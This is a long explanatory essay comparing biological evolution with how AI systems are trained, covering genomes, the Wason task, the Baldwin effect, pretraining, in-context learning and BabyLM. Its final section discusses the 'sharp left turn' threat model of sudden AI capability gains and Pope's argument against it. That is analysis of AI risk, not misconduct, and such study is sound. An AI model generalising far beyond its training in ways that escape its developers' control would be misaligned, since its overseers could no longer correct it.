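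The two sides disagree partly because they focus on different animals. Zador himself describes humans as an outlier that spends more time learning than perhaps any other species. The two sides also have different views of what the genome contains.

Byrnes compares the genome to a code repository, where a few megabytes is a lot, and expects its code for the brain to have two main parts. The first is a set of learning algorithms, including the layout of the networks they run on and hyperparameters that vary between brain regions and with age. The second contains the reward function, reflexes and housekeeping such as heart rate control.

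The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, and the psychologist Steven Pinker, expect many specialised modules, perhaps one each for reasoning about living things, physical objects and social life. Each module would learn, but would start with some content already in place. A child learning about animals would start with assumptions about animals, such as that they have young of their own kind. Byrnes instead expects the child to use the same learning machinery that it uses for much else.

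The size of the genome doesn't decide between them. The g-network that stored digit recognition has about 2,000 parameters, which take up 8 kilobytes at ordinary precision. By this rough comparison, 7.5 megabytes could hold more than 900 skills of that size, provided that selection had found them. If Kimura and Worden are right that selection stores only about one bit per generation, finding them would be harder than fitting them in. A single 8-kilobyte skill would then take up everything selection stored in about 64,000 generations, or about 1.6 million years of human evolution.

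### The Wason selection task

The best-known evidence for a human module comes from a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards each have a number on one face and a colour on the other. The visible faces show 3, 8, red and brown. Which cards do you have to turn over to check the rule that a card with an even number on one face is red on the other?

The answer is the 8 and the brown card, because only an even number paired with a colour other than red can break the rule. Most people get this wrong, often by choosing the red card. Suppose instead that each card describes a customer in a bar, with a drink on one face and an age on the other. The visible faces show beer, cola, 25 and 16, and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be over 18. Far more people correctly choose the beer and the 16, although the logic is the same.

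Cosmides and Tooby explained this by an innate ability to detect cheats. Our ancestors needed to notice people who took a benefit without meeting its condition, as someone who drinks under age does. Yudkowsky relied on this explanation when he told Alexander that humans are not blank slates.

The obvious objection is that the bar is more familiar than coloured cards. Cosmides and Tooby tried to exclude this explanation by testing rules about everyday things that involve no cheating, such as "If a person goes to Boston, then he takes the subway". People did badly on these too. Byrnes thinks this control is inadequate because anyone who hears "alcohol" and "under 18" can guess the rule before the experimenter states it, and can then look for offenders without understanding "if" and "then". The Boston rule can't be guessed this way, since plenty of visitors walk. He proposed an equally obvious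 rule that has nothing to do with cheating: if the stove is hot, don't put your hand on it.

Another reader of the exchange tried something similar on text-davinci-003, an OpenAI language model from 2022. It failed the standard puzzle in all ten attempts and solved a version about hands and hot stoves in nine out of ten. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the stove question asked directly whether anyone had a hand on a hot stove, so the solver could see what a violation looks like. But DeepMind researchers also reported in 2022 that language models reason better about realistic rules than arbitrary ones, on this puzzle and others.

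A language model starts from random weights and has no innate cheat detector, so learning alone can produce a pattern like the human one. The Wason task is therefore no longer good evidence that people have such a detector, and Yudkowsky's argument needs other support. The result doesn't show that people lack the detector, because the model learned from text by humans, who may have one and may have left traces of it in their writing. Byrnes is open to the idea that evolution gave us something that helps us catch cheats, though he would expect to find it in the reward function.

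### Can a genome refer to a learned concept?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has made a more general argument against innate content. Suppose that selection favored people who dread losing the respect of their group. The simplest design would connect the neurons that represent this idea in an adult's brain to the circuits for fear. But each brain forms the idea from its own experiences, presumably in different neurons from the next brain. The genome was fixed decades earlier, so it cannot specify which neurons those will be. A researcher would have the same difficulty saying, before training, which weights in a network would come to represent dogs.

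Turner concludes that the genome can specify only fairly simple circuits, such as rewards for sugar and for warmth, and that the rest of what people value comes from learning with those rewards. A reward for sugar can lead to a love of ice cream, although nothing in the genome refers to ice cream.

Some animals have complicated skills at birth, which shows that a genome can store more elaborate behaviour than Turner's conclusion suggests. Besides the burrowing mice, there are spiders that hunt without practice, and *Complex computation from developmental priors* adds newly hatched turtles that head for the sea and mice that react to a looming shape. But none of these skills requires the genome to locate a learned concept, so Turner's point about learned concepts still stands. A looming shape is a dark patch that grows on the retina, and the wiring of the eye is much the same in every mouse.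 A burrow could come from rules about when to dig, turn and stop, stated in terms of touch and muscles.

Shuvaev and colleagues also list a monkey's fear of snakes, but this case is less clear. In experiments by Susan Mineka and Michael Cook in the 1980s, monkeys raised in a laboratory showed little fear of snakes until they saw other monkeys react to one, and then they quickly acquired the fear. When the experimenters edited videos so that the frightened monkey seemed to be looking at flowers, the monkeys watching did not become afraid of flowers. The monkeys apparently inherited a readiness to learn the fear of snakes, which seeing other monkeys' reactions then triggered.

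A genome has at least two ways to influence values that involve learned concepts. One is to start with a crude detector. Human babies can tell faces apart soon after birth, and Zador cites monkeys that preferred faces the first time they saw any. A detector for roughly face-shaped things makes a baby look at people, and the baby then learns what people are like by looking at them. A reward that the crude detector triggers can become attached to the richer concept of a person because the two occur together.

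Yudkowsky suggested the other in his conversation with Alexander. People predict each other partly by simulating what they themselves would think in the other's place. If the brain already does this, a small extra circuit could let some of the resulting feeling through, so that we wince when someone else drops a rock on their foot. People with this circuit would be better at doing favours, and so would receive more in return. No gene would have to specify the concept of another person's pain, because the circuit would mostly reuse the machinery for feeling one's own. This is speculation, and Yudkowsky admitted that nobody can say how genes build empathy. But it makes Turner's argument less decisive, since even a quite abstract value can need only a simple instruction.

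### How slow search shapes fast learning

Selection also determines how much to leave to learning. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated a case simple enough to calculate by hand. An organism's brain has 20 possible connections, and the organism gains an advantage only if all 20 are set correctly, so 19 correct settings are no better than none. There are 2<sup>20</sup>, or just over a million, combinations.

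Each connection has its own gene, which comes in three forms. One sets the connection correctly, another sets it incorrectly, and the third, written "?", leaves it open. An organism can try 1,000 random settings of its open connections during its life. If it finds the right combination, it recognises this and keeps it. According to *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024), each generation has 1,000 organisms, and those that succeed earlier are more likely to become parents. At the start, each gene has a 50 per cent chance of being "?" and a 25 per cent chance of being each of the other two forms.

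An organism with even one incorrect gene can never succeed. The chance of having none is 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.3 per cent, so only about three organisms in the first generation can succeed. Their chances depend on how many connections are left open to learning. With ten open connections, each guess has one chance in 1,024 of being right, and 1,000 guesses give a 62 per cent chance of success. With five, finding the right setting takes 32 guesses on average. Learning therefore lets selection favour a partly correct genome over a less correct one, which it could not do otherwise.

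In Hinton and Nowlan's simulations with learning, incorrect genes had disappeared by about the twentieth generation, after some 20,000 organisms. A search by genes alone would need around a million organisms to find the correct combination once. Without learning, the simulated population never solved the problem. Even if an organism had been born with the combination, mating with an ordinary partner would have broken it up in the offspring. Learning moved the guessing from births to moments within a life, and each guess then takes far fewer resources. It did not reduce the number of guesses, since 20,000 organisms can make up to 20 million.

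What the organisms learned never changed their genes. That would require working backwards from a brain to the genes that would have grown it, a calculation Hinton and Nowlan point out would be hard. Selection depended only on which organisms succeeded and how soon. This indirect influence of learning on evolution is called the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896.

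Houghton reports that about 45 per cent of the genes were still "?" at the end, so nine of the 20 connections remained open to learning. Hinton and Nowlan explain that there is little selection pressure to fix the last few connections, because learning can find them in a few guesses. That explanation works for three or four connections but not for nine, which take 512 guesses on average, or half a lifetime. In 1993, Inman Harvey attributed the leftover question marks largely to genetic drift. So when a species leaves something to learning, we can't assume that selection favoured leaving it.

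Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge that if each correct connection helped a little by itself, selection could climb without learning, and the Baldwin effect would hardly matter. Cooperation can also create a fitness slope. Houghton replaced learning with cooperation, so that a group of four succeeded if every correct gene was present in at least one member, and the average number of correct genes rose quickly from 6 to 16 out of 20.

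#### Knowing more or learning faster

Selection can help a learner by giving it better starting knowledge or a better way of learning. Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, works out when each pays. His example is a flock of young birds that have to identify one predator after another. Every mistake carries a small chance ε of death. A bird that makes *F* mistakes survives its childhood with probability

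$$(1-\varepsilon)^F$$

Suppose ε is 1 per cent and two birds reach adulthood equally skilled, but one made 60 mistakes while learning and the other 20. The first had a 55 per cent chance of surviving and the second 82 per cent. Selection therefore depends on the whole learning curve, not only on final skill.

Grimmer shows that the direction in which selection pushes the genes is the sum of two parts, one from their effect on the brain's initial state and one from their effect on its learning rule. If the same predators return in every generation, a bird that recognises them at birth avoids nearly all mistakes. If each generation meets new predators, that knowledge is useless or harmful, and only a better learning rule is a lasting improvement. The fruit flies selected with quinine faced the second situation, and they became better learners without acquiring a fixed taste for either fruit.

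On this account, whether the genome holds modules or general learning algorithms is an empirical question, and the answer differs for each ability. Innate content about faces, snakes and cheats is plausible because they have been around for a very long time, but reading is too recent for the genome to contain anything specific to it.

### Evolving the starting weights of a network

Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, combine selection and gradient descent by treating a network's starting weights as its genome. Each network trains on the task for a while by gradient descent, and its score afterwards determines its chance of having offspring. The offspring inherit the parent's weights from before training, with random noise added. As in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, what a network learns affects the next generation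 only through selection.

Without further training, the evolved networks performed poorly. They balanced a pole on a moving platform for about 5 time steps, no better than the 7 for untrained networks. Networks produced by selection alone or gradient descent alone reached the maximum of 1,000. In a second task, networks had to learn facts about animals and plants, such as that a canary can fly. Their starting error did not fall over 4,000 generations.

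But the networks had evolved to learn faster. A network with random weights needed about 1,600 passes through the data to learn the facts, while one from the last generation needed 148.

Shuvaev and colleagues found the reverse. Their networks began with the skill but learned no faster. The results probably differ because Shuvaev and colleagues looked for weights that worked before practice, while Midler and Vazquez scored networks only afterwards.

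*eLife* published Midler and Vazquez's work with its reviews, calling the work useful but its evidence incomplete. One reviewer asked for a comparison with networks that train briefly, receive noise and train again without selection, because it is unclear how much of the gain comes from selection. The same reviewer noted that an animal is unlikely to inherit every weight exactly, and that evolution prepares a brain for many tasks rather than one. Another reviewer considered the method a rediscovery, since researchers had already evolved starting weights for networks that learn by gradient descent. This reviewer also suspected that the results depend heavily on the settings. Each network trained for only 100 passes per generation, while the final ones needed 148, so slightly longer training might have produced networks that visibly mastered the task.

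With 100 networks per generation, 4,000 generations and 100 passes per network, the search used 40 million passes to save about 1,450 per learner. Copying the method is therefore worthwhile only if a great many learners start from the result. This is true of a species, because every newborn benefits from the same past selection.

### From past dangers to new ones

Midler and Vazquez evolved and tested their networks on the same task. Animals also deal with situations their ancestors never met, and in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, Frank (2026) tries to explain why selection would produce that ability. He compares a brain that recognises the exact outline of a rattlesnake with one that recognises snakes in general. Both do equally well as long as rattlesnakes are the only snakes around.

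Frank takes his answer from machine learning. As a neural network grows, its error on new data first falls and then rises, peaking when the network has just enough adjustable parameters to fit every training example exactly. The error often falls again when the network grows well beyond that point, a pattern researchers call double descent. This surprised them because statisticians used to expect that a model with too many parameters would memorise its training data and fail on anything new.

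One explanation is that a network with just enough parameters to fit the data, including its accidental details, can do so in essentially one way, while a much larger network can do so in many ways. The simple, smooth ones occupy larger regions of the space of possible weights, so training is more likely to find one. Extra parameters also let a network keep accidental details separate from the real pattern.

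Frank proposes that selection works the same way. The connections in a gene network or a brain are the parameters, past environments are the training data, and new environments are the test. If many genetic variants handled the snakes in past environments equally well, selection would be more likely to find one that treats snakes as a class. He predicts that organisms with more complex gene regulation will generalise better, yeast better than bacteria and animals better than yeast. He also expects old circuits to generalise better than recently evolved ones, by analogy with neural networks that memorise early in training and generalise later.

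Varied conditions should also favor broad abilities. Frank cites earlier work in which gene circuits that evolved under changing environments could also handle new ones. The fruit flies are a real example, since their improved learning carried over to new fruits. Genetic drift is another reason to expect broad abilities, because it outweighs the small benefit of a response to any single rare danger.

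Frank offers no new data, and the analogy might fail. Evidence for double descent comes mostly from networks trained with gradients, where adding parameters only requires more computing. In an organism, each extra functional part is another place where copying errors can do harm. *Fitness and overfitness*, which also treats evolution as learning, concludes that organisms too complex for their environment do worse, so complexity should come to match that of the environment. Zador attributes generalisation to the genome's limited size, whereas Frank attributes it to a regulatory system with many parameters. The two ideas are compatible if a large system tends to settle on solutions that can be described briefly, but nobody has shown that this happens in genomes.

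### Copying a human instinct

An engineer who wanted to build an agent that is troubled when others get hurt, roughly as people are, probably couldn't do it just by giving the agent a human childhood. Byrnes argues that a parent can only occasionally control what a child finds rewarding. If defiance feels good, the child can enjoy defiant thoughts hundreds of times a day, while the parent can withhold dessert once. The drives that make an upbringing work are innate in children, so the engineer would have to build them into the agent.

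Byrnes thinks a programmer needs to work out the human reward function, code something like it along with a suitable learning algorithm, and then give the agent the right experiences. This might take surprisingly little code, but neuroscientists don't yet know what to write. The programmer's advantage over a parent is that she can write the reward function herself.

If Cosmides, Tooby and Pinker are right, there is more to copy than the reward function. Concern for others might depend on modules for reading faces, keeping track of favours and recognising kin, and learning how one module works may reveal little about the rest. Even a perfect copy of the human reward function would then not be enough, because the learner would lack the concepts that the function uses.

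Alexander asked why engineers couldn't observe how evolution implemented human morality and build an AI with the same design. Yudkowsky again answered by discussing ordinary gradient descent on a huge network, but engineers could specify the wiring instructions directly, as they already do with a network's architecture. The better objection is that nobody knows what those instructions are.

Zador would have engineers look for such rules in the wiring of animal brains. The convolutional network is a good precedent. It applies the same small set of weights to every patch of an image, so it doesn't have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each corner. Its inventors took the idea partly from the visual cortex, and it takes only a few lines of code. But a rule that helps a network see is much easier to test than one meant to make an agent kind.

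Grimmer suggests evolving innate structure in simulation instead of writing it by hand. The engineer would need to know which evolutionary pressures produced that structure in humans. Yudkowsky thinks these pressures were complicated, involving imperfect reputations and a long arms race between deceivers and those trying to detect them. He thinks reproducing them would require "something a lot like Earth", and that it would be wrong to subject beings who can feel to them. A simpler simulation would avoid some of these problems, but it might evolve simpler morals.

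Turner's argument suggests that an engineer should not try to specify "other people's pain" before training, when the agent has no such concept. A genome is fixed at conception, but an engineer can let a network learn about people first, then look inside it for the concept of someone being hurt and attach a penalty to that concept. She would have to be sure that she had found the right concept and that further training would not change what it represents.

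## Testing whether pretraining plays the part of evolution

Natural selection can also be compared with pretraining alone. Pretraining is then the slow outer loop, and whatever the model learns afterwards is the fast inner loop. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues called pretraining the outer loop and called the inner loop in-context learning, which happens while the model reads a single input.

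Given the input "lamp: ampl, fork: orkf, desk:", a capable model continues with "eskd". Its weights don't change, and it keeps nothing of the rule once the input is gone. Developers did not have to train this ability separately. Ordinary text is full of lists and tables that follow a pattern, and a network that picks up the pattern from the first few lines predicts the rest better, so gradient descent strengthens the parts of the network that do this.

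Brown and colleagues were unsure how much of this was learning. A model that translates into French after three examples may have learned the task from them, or the examples may only have prompted it to use a skill it already had.

### Pretraining as "crappy evolution"

Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, called pretraining "crappy evolution" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Andrej Karpathy*). A newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, so evolution must have built a great deal into it. Karpathy said that engineers don't know how to rerun evolution, but that imitating internet documents also produces something with a lot built in, which reinforcement learning can start from.

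Patel objected that a genome cannot hold a brain's synapse strengths, whereas a model's weights are its brain. He thinks evolution is more like a search for a learning algorithm. Karpathy largely agreed, and answered that pretraining does two unrelated things, storing facts and building small algorithms inside the network, including the ones behind in-context learning. Only the algorithms resemble what Patel thinks evolution supplied. Karpathy would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep what he calls a cognitive core, because he suspects that models rely too heavily on memorized knowledge. Such a model would fit the comparison much better than existing ones do, but he described it as a goal for future research.

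In February 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told Patel in *Dario Amodei* that pretraining and reinforcement learning both lie somewhere between human evolution and human learning, and that in-context learning lies between long-term and short-term human learning. A language model starts from random weights, while a brain starts with regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs, so training also has to supply some of the structure that evolution gives the brain. That seems right, but it doesn't specify which features pretraining shares with evolution and which it shares with learning within a lifetime, and any inference from the comparison depends on this.

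### What the slow process hands over

A model produces its answer by applying its weights θ to an input *c*. An animal's behaviour also depends on the strengths of its connections, θ′, but these have a longer history:

$$\text{model: } f_{\theta}(c) \qquad\qquad \text{animal: } f_{\theta'}(c), \quad \theta' = \text{learn}_g\big(\text{grow}(g),\, E\big)$$

Here *g* is the genome and *E* is the animal's experience. Pretraining sets θ, which directly produces the answer. Selection sets only *g*, a recipe for growing and training a brain. A pretrained model can therefore give the date of the Battle of Hastings in reply to the first question anyone asks it, while no newborn knows the date, however long selection has acted on its ancestors.

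| Slow process | Fast process | What the fast process starts with | What it changes | Where its signal comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Learning in one lifetime | A brain grown from a genome | Synapse strengths | Innate drives and failed predictions |
| Pretraining | In-context learning | Every pretrained weight | Activations only | The text in the input |
| Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Every pretrained weight | The same weights | Rewards that developers choose |

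For selection to work like pretraining followed by reinforcement learning, a baby would have to be born with a copy of an adult's brain. Midler and Vazquez's simulation is closer to nature, because each network inherited the weights its parent had before training.

The last column also shows that evolution supplies the drives that guide an animal's learning, while pretraining supplies no reward function for the reinforcement learning that follows. In *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. He stayed articulate and could still solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suggests that emotions work as a built-in sense of how well a decision is going, and he isn't sure that pretraining can provide an equivalent. The case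 shows that a person needs emotions to make decisions. It is weaker evidence that evolution fixed the content of those emotions, since the man had also had years of experience attaching them to money and clothes.

### Does a model learn from its input?

Karpathy recalled research in which a network learned to fit a straight line to pairs of numbers in its input. In what he thought was the same work, the researchers also set a network's weights by hand so that its layers carried out gradient descent.

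The rent example shows how that is possible. Suppose the input describes a one-room flat that rents for 5 and a two-room flat that rents for 10, and asks about a three-room flat. Ordinary gradient descent could start from *w* = 0. The slope of the total squared error there is −2 × (1 × 5 + 2 × 10) = −50, so one step with a learning rate of 0.1 gives *w* = 5 and a predicted rent of 15.

Attention, the part of a language model that combines information from different places in the input, can reach the same answer without calculating any slope. A simplified attention layer compares the new flat with each earlier one by multiplying their numbers of rooms, which gives 3 and 6. It multiplies each earlier rent by the matching figure, adds the results, and scales the total by a fixed weight of 0.2:

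$$0.2 \times (3 \times 5 + 6 \times 10) = 15$$

In general, both methods calculate $2\eta\, x \sum_i x_i y_i$, where *x* is the new flat's number of rooms and the sum runs over the flats in the input. The attention layer's weights stay the same throughout, so a network with fixed weights can contain a learning algorithm, as this pairing requires. This doesn't show whether language models use this particular algorithm on ordinary text, which Karpathy offered only as a possibility.

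Patel suggested that models might seem more intelligent in context because they take in more information per token there than during training. Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 3, released in 2024, can store about 0.07 bits in its weights per token of training text. When it reads an input, its temporary memory grows by about 320 kilobytes per token, about 35 million times as much. Karpathy accepted the general point and compared the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the input to working memory.

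The ratio of 35 million compares storage, though, and most of those 320 kilobytes hold the network's own computations. A token carries at most about 17 bits of new information, however much memory the network uses for it. Comparing 17 bits with 0.07 lowers the ratio to about 240, which is still heavily in favour of the input.

These figures also bear on Byrnes's 2021 doubt that activations could hold what a bicycle mechanic learns on the job. At 320 kilobytes per token, an input of a million tokens would fill 320 gigabytes, more than twice the space the weights take up. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, roughly what a child hears in six weeks to four and a half months. Storage is therefore no longer the obvious obstacle, but using what is stored may be, since Patel said people report worse results with very long inputs. Amodei thought this happens partly because developers train a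 model on shorter inputs than they later let it accept, and called it an engineering problem.

Amodei's best evidence that in-context learning can replace months of learning on the job comes from programming. A new employee might need six months to understand a company's code, whereas the model reads the code and starts work. Patel replied that code is unusual because much of what a programmer has to know is already written down in it. His own video editors spend months learning his tastes and his audience's, and he has found no way to teach a model in the same way. Both observations can be true, because in-context learning substitutes for learning within a lifetime where someone has already written down the relevant experience.

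### How much more text a model needs

By common estimates, a child hears 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age twelve. Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words, or 130,000 to 470,000 times as many as the child heard. Developers of the strongest current models rarely publish their figures, but *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) puts the typical amount at trillions of words.

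The twelve-year-old knows far fewer facts than the model. Sutskever complains that models know their facts less deeply than people do, and still make mistakes that even a fifteen-year-old avoids. He considers pretraining an attempt to do the work of both evolution and childhood, and doubts that it has any true human counterpart.

Some of the missing data might reach the child through other senses. By one estimate, a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits per second. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, so two eyes would have sent about 10<sup>15</sup> bits, four times the most that 15 trillion tokens could contain. However, nearly all of this data is repetitive, and blind children learn to speak fluently. Vision may explain how a child knows what happens to a dropped cup, but it can't make up for 11 trillion missing words.

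### Training language models on a child's ration

In the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, researchers train language models on roughly the amount of language that a child receives. For the fourth round, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, set limits of 100 million words for the Strict track and 10 million for Strict-Small, and added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. Teams may train on the same text repeatedly, up to a total of 1 billion words in Strict and 100 million in Strict-Small, which amounts to ten passes (*Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, 2026). The standard tracks do not limit computation, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out, so the challenge tests how well models learn from limited data, regardless of how much computation they use.

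One of the main tests, BLiMP, presents pairs of sentences that differ in a single point of grammar, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". The model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. People who took the original test chose the intended sentence about 89 per cent of the time. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best score in any of the three official languages on the public leaderboard of 6 May 2026 was 80.75 per cent, for an English model. The paper's own model, trained only on French and within the 100-million-word limit, scored 85.97 per cent on a similar test for Quebec French. The two tests contain different sentences, so the higher score need not mean a better model. The leaderboard was also interim, and later entries may have beaten both scores.

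These networks started from random weights, which natural selection had not shaped for language. If children could learn grammar only because evolution had supplied the equivalent of trillions of words, we would expect the networks to do little better than guessing. They do much better, which is fairly good evidence that most of the grammar BLiMP tests can be learned from as many words of text as a child hears.

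These results don't show that children need no special preparation. The networks received clean text with the words already separated, while a baby has to find the words in a stream of sound. The networks also went over the text up to ten times. Choosing between two sentences doesn't test whether a network can follow an argument or learn a card game from one explanation, as a twelve-year-old can.

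Much of the research in the challenge goes into the training method rather than the data. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) reported on the 2025 round in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*. *Squeezing More from Limited Data* identifies the winner on language tasks in the Strict-Small track as a masked language model, which learns by filling in hidden words instead of always predicting the next one. Its designers had the program change which words it hid as training went on. Other strong entries combined both kinds of prediction. In this research, people change the training method, try the result and keep what works. In Byrnes's pairing, that process corresponds to natural selection, and the pretraining run that follows corresponds to a child's learning.

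### Did evolution supply the missing data?

Amodei explains the data gap partly by evolution, which gave people many of their starting assumptions. Sutskever finds this convincing for vision, hearing and movement. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, but can already recognise cars. Sutskever thinks he could recognise them well enough for driving when he was five, though he had spent most of his time in his parents' house. Our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so selection had time to prepare us for both.

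The literal version of this explanation fails because the genome is far too small to store anything like what Llama 3 extracted from its text. A network with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, nearly 190 times the size of the whole genome, and the part of the genome that wires the brain may come to only 7.5 megabytes.

But a short instruction can greatly reduce the data a learner needs without containing any of that data. For example, a convolutional network uses the same weights across an image, so it may learn to detect edges in 1,000 patches from a thousandth as many examples as a network with separate weights for each patch. Sutskever similarly credits evolution with "a small amount of the most useful information possible". So the genome is too small to hold as much knowledge as a model's weights, but it could still encode a way of learning that needs far less text.

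#### Skills too new for selection

Sutskever argues from skills that our ancestors didn't have. People learn mathematics and programming from very little data, although natural selection has had no time to prepare them for either. He concludes that people probably just have a better general method of learning. He also includes language, but puts more weight on mathematics and programming.

The dates support him on reading and mathematics. Writing is about 5,000 years old, or 200 generations. Even if a gene variant had given its carriers a 1 per cent advantage through reading in every generation, its share would have grown only about sevenfold, from 1 person in 1,000 to 7 in 1,000. The true effect must have been smaller, because until recently most people couldn't read. Language is much older. Estimates of its age commonly start at around 100,000 years, or 4,000 generations. A variant with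 the same advantage would need about half that time to spread through a population of 10,000. Selection may well have prepared children for speech, so fast language learning is weaker evidence of a general learning method than fast algebra learning is.

Reading and algebra are also imperfect tests. A child who learns to read already recognises shapes and understands speech, so reading relies partly on very old abilities. People also designed alphabets and number systems and kept the ones that others could learn, whereas no alphabet was developed to suit a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. Some of the human advantage in these subjects may therefore come from how well the material suits human learners. I still think the learning method explains more of the advantage, because the gap is so large and a student can learn a notation invented last year, but Sutskever's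 argument doesn't establish this.

### Reinforcement learning as the inner loop

Karpathy compares pretraining to evolution because it gives reinforcement learning a starting point. If so, reinforcement learning should be quick and efficient, like learning in childhood. Patel questioned Amodei about this. If pretraining is like evolution, he argued, its need for enormous amounts of data is understandable, but it should produce a model that needs little teaching. He asked why companies then build special practice environments to teach models to use Slack or a web browser.

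Amodei answered that he expects reinforcement learning on a broad enough range of tasks to produce skill at tasks outside that range, so the aim is not to teach each skill separately. He compared this to pretraining. OpenAI trained the first GPT on a narrow collection of fiction, and it generalised poorly to other kinds of text. GPT-2 was trained on a wider range of text and generalised much better. His argument is a reasonable defence of the environments, but it puts reinforcement learning in the slow loop with pretraining and leaves only in-context learning in the fast one. Karpathy and Amodei both compare training to evolution, but they disagree about which stage of learning corresponds to the start of a lifetime.

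The way reinforcement learning works counts against comparing it to an animal's lifetime, with pretraining as the evolution that came before. It changes the same weights that pretraining set, and can damage abilities the model already has, whereas nothing a mouse learns alters its genome. It can also make particular steps in a model's long chain of reasoning more or less likely in future, while natural selection doesn't use any record of what an animal saw or thought during its life.

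### Learning after release

Richard Sutton, the author of the "bitter lesson", disagrees that imitating text gives a model a useful start. In *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), he told Patel that prior knowledge must be a first guess that experience can later confirm or correct. A language model learns what a person would say next. In Sutton's view, it has no goal that would make one reply better than another, and a surprising answer from a user does not change it. He added that squirrels learn about the world without anyone showing them correct actions.

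Patel pointed to models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after reinforcement learning on top of pretraining. Sutton replied that mathematics is different because it resembles planning, while the physical world has to be learned from its consequences. His reply concedes much of Patel's point. GRPO improved the pretrained models that Qiu and colleagues tested on Countdown, so pretraining had provided a start that rewards could correct, at least where a program can check the answer. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton said that prior knowledge and learning need not conflict in principle, but that in practice people who favour prior knowledge tend to neglect learning. The interview was about Oak Lab, a company that he and Javed founded to build agents that learn continually, so he has a commercial interest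 in the point.

His complaint about released models is easier to confirm. Developers normally freeze a model's weights before people start using it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that apparent memory between conversations is usually a separate store of notes that the model can access. If developers kept training the model on each new experience, the changes would tend to overwrite older knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The brain avoids the worst of this because the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and fairly separately from one another, while the neocortex changes slowly.

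An animal therefore inherits machinery for continuing to learn, and pretraining has not yet produced an equivalent in the weights. Engineers are trying to add one by hand. One common workaround, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, which suits small updates better than large new skills. According to Transformer, Google's Titans design attaches a small memory network that changes its own weights whenever something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen. In these cases people design the new learning rule, so engineers are again doing what evolution did for animals.

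In February 2026, Amodei thought there was a good chance that continual learning would be solved within a year or two, and that existing methods might be enough for most purposes without it. If it is solved, the case for treating pretraining as evolution gets weaker. A model that kept changing its weights during use would store what it learned on the job in the same place as what it learned from the internet, just as an adult's brain stores what it learned at school and at work. Pretraining would then look like the early part of one long education. Sutton also expects such agents to pass on what they have learned. Each new agent would start as a copy of an experienced one, which no animal can do for its young, and this would save far more time than learning from people.

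## Checking arguments about sudden gains in capability

Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to turn the first nervous systems into human brains. Humans then went from stone tools to Moon landings in a few hundred thousand years. Some people who expect a sharp left turn in AI treat this speedup as a precedent for what a faster learner inside a network might do.

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, named the conjecture in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects that some team's AI will eventually generalise far enough beyond its training to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He thinks it probably wouldn't need explicit training for its most impressive feats, just as people reached the Moon without selection first weeding out bad rocket engineers for many generations. His argument doesn't depend on an AI that redesigns itself, since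 people outstrip every other animal without being able to redesign their own minds.

Soares thinks that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so a system that developers push far enough will become generally competent. To show that the change can be abrupt, he points out that humans with machines far outperform other animals in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. These records do show an abrupt change, but it came from knowledge that many generations collected rather than from a change in what a single mind can do. Someone who grew up alone in a forest could no more build an aircraft than a chimpanzee could. The precedent therefore applies to AI only if AI has yet to go through a similar change.

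### Pope's explanation of the human case

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope argues that evolution is not evidence that AI capabilities will jump suddenly. He starts with an ordinary animal species. Its members take billions of learning steps during their lives, then die, and almost everything they learned is lost. Selection makes one small change to the gene pool, and the next generation starts learning from scratch.

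Human culture prevented part of this loss. Adults taught children some of what they knew, so each generation could build on the last. Brains already learned far faster than selection did, and Pope thinks the accumulation of that learning explains the whole acceleration, without a sudden improvement in brains.

AI developers put most of their computation into one long training run, in which every update builds on the weights from earlier updates. They don't train a network for billions of steps, delete it, and then slightly adjust the settings for the next one. Pope therefore thinks AI training has no comparable loss of learning to repair.

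He points out that OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation, so the company did not need a vast number of full-sized trial runs. He also cites a method with nested loops. Researchers had used 10 to 40 times as much computation in its inner loop as in its outer loop, but later researchers got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner loop. He argues that nobody would deliberately build a system with an inner loop a billion times as active as its outer loop, because that would waste computation.

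Developers do start most new models from random weights, which looks like a smaller version of the same loss. Pope replies that each leading model uses several times as much computation as the one before, so there is little to recover. If each model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used only

$$\frac{1}{10}+\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{1000}+\cdots=\frac{1}{9}$$

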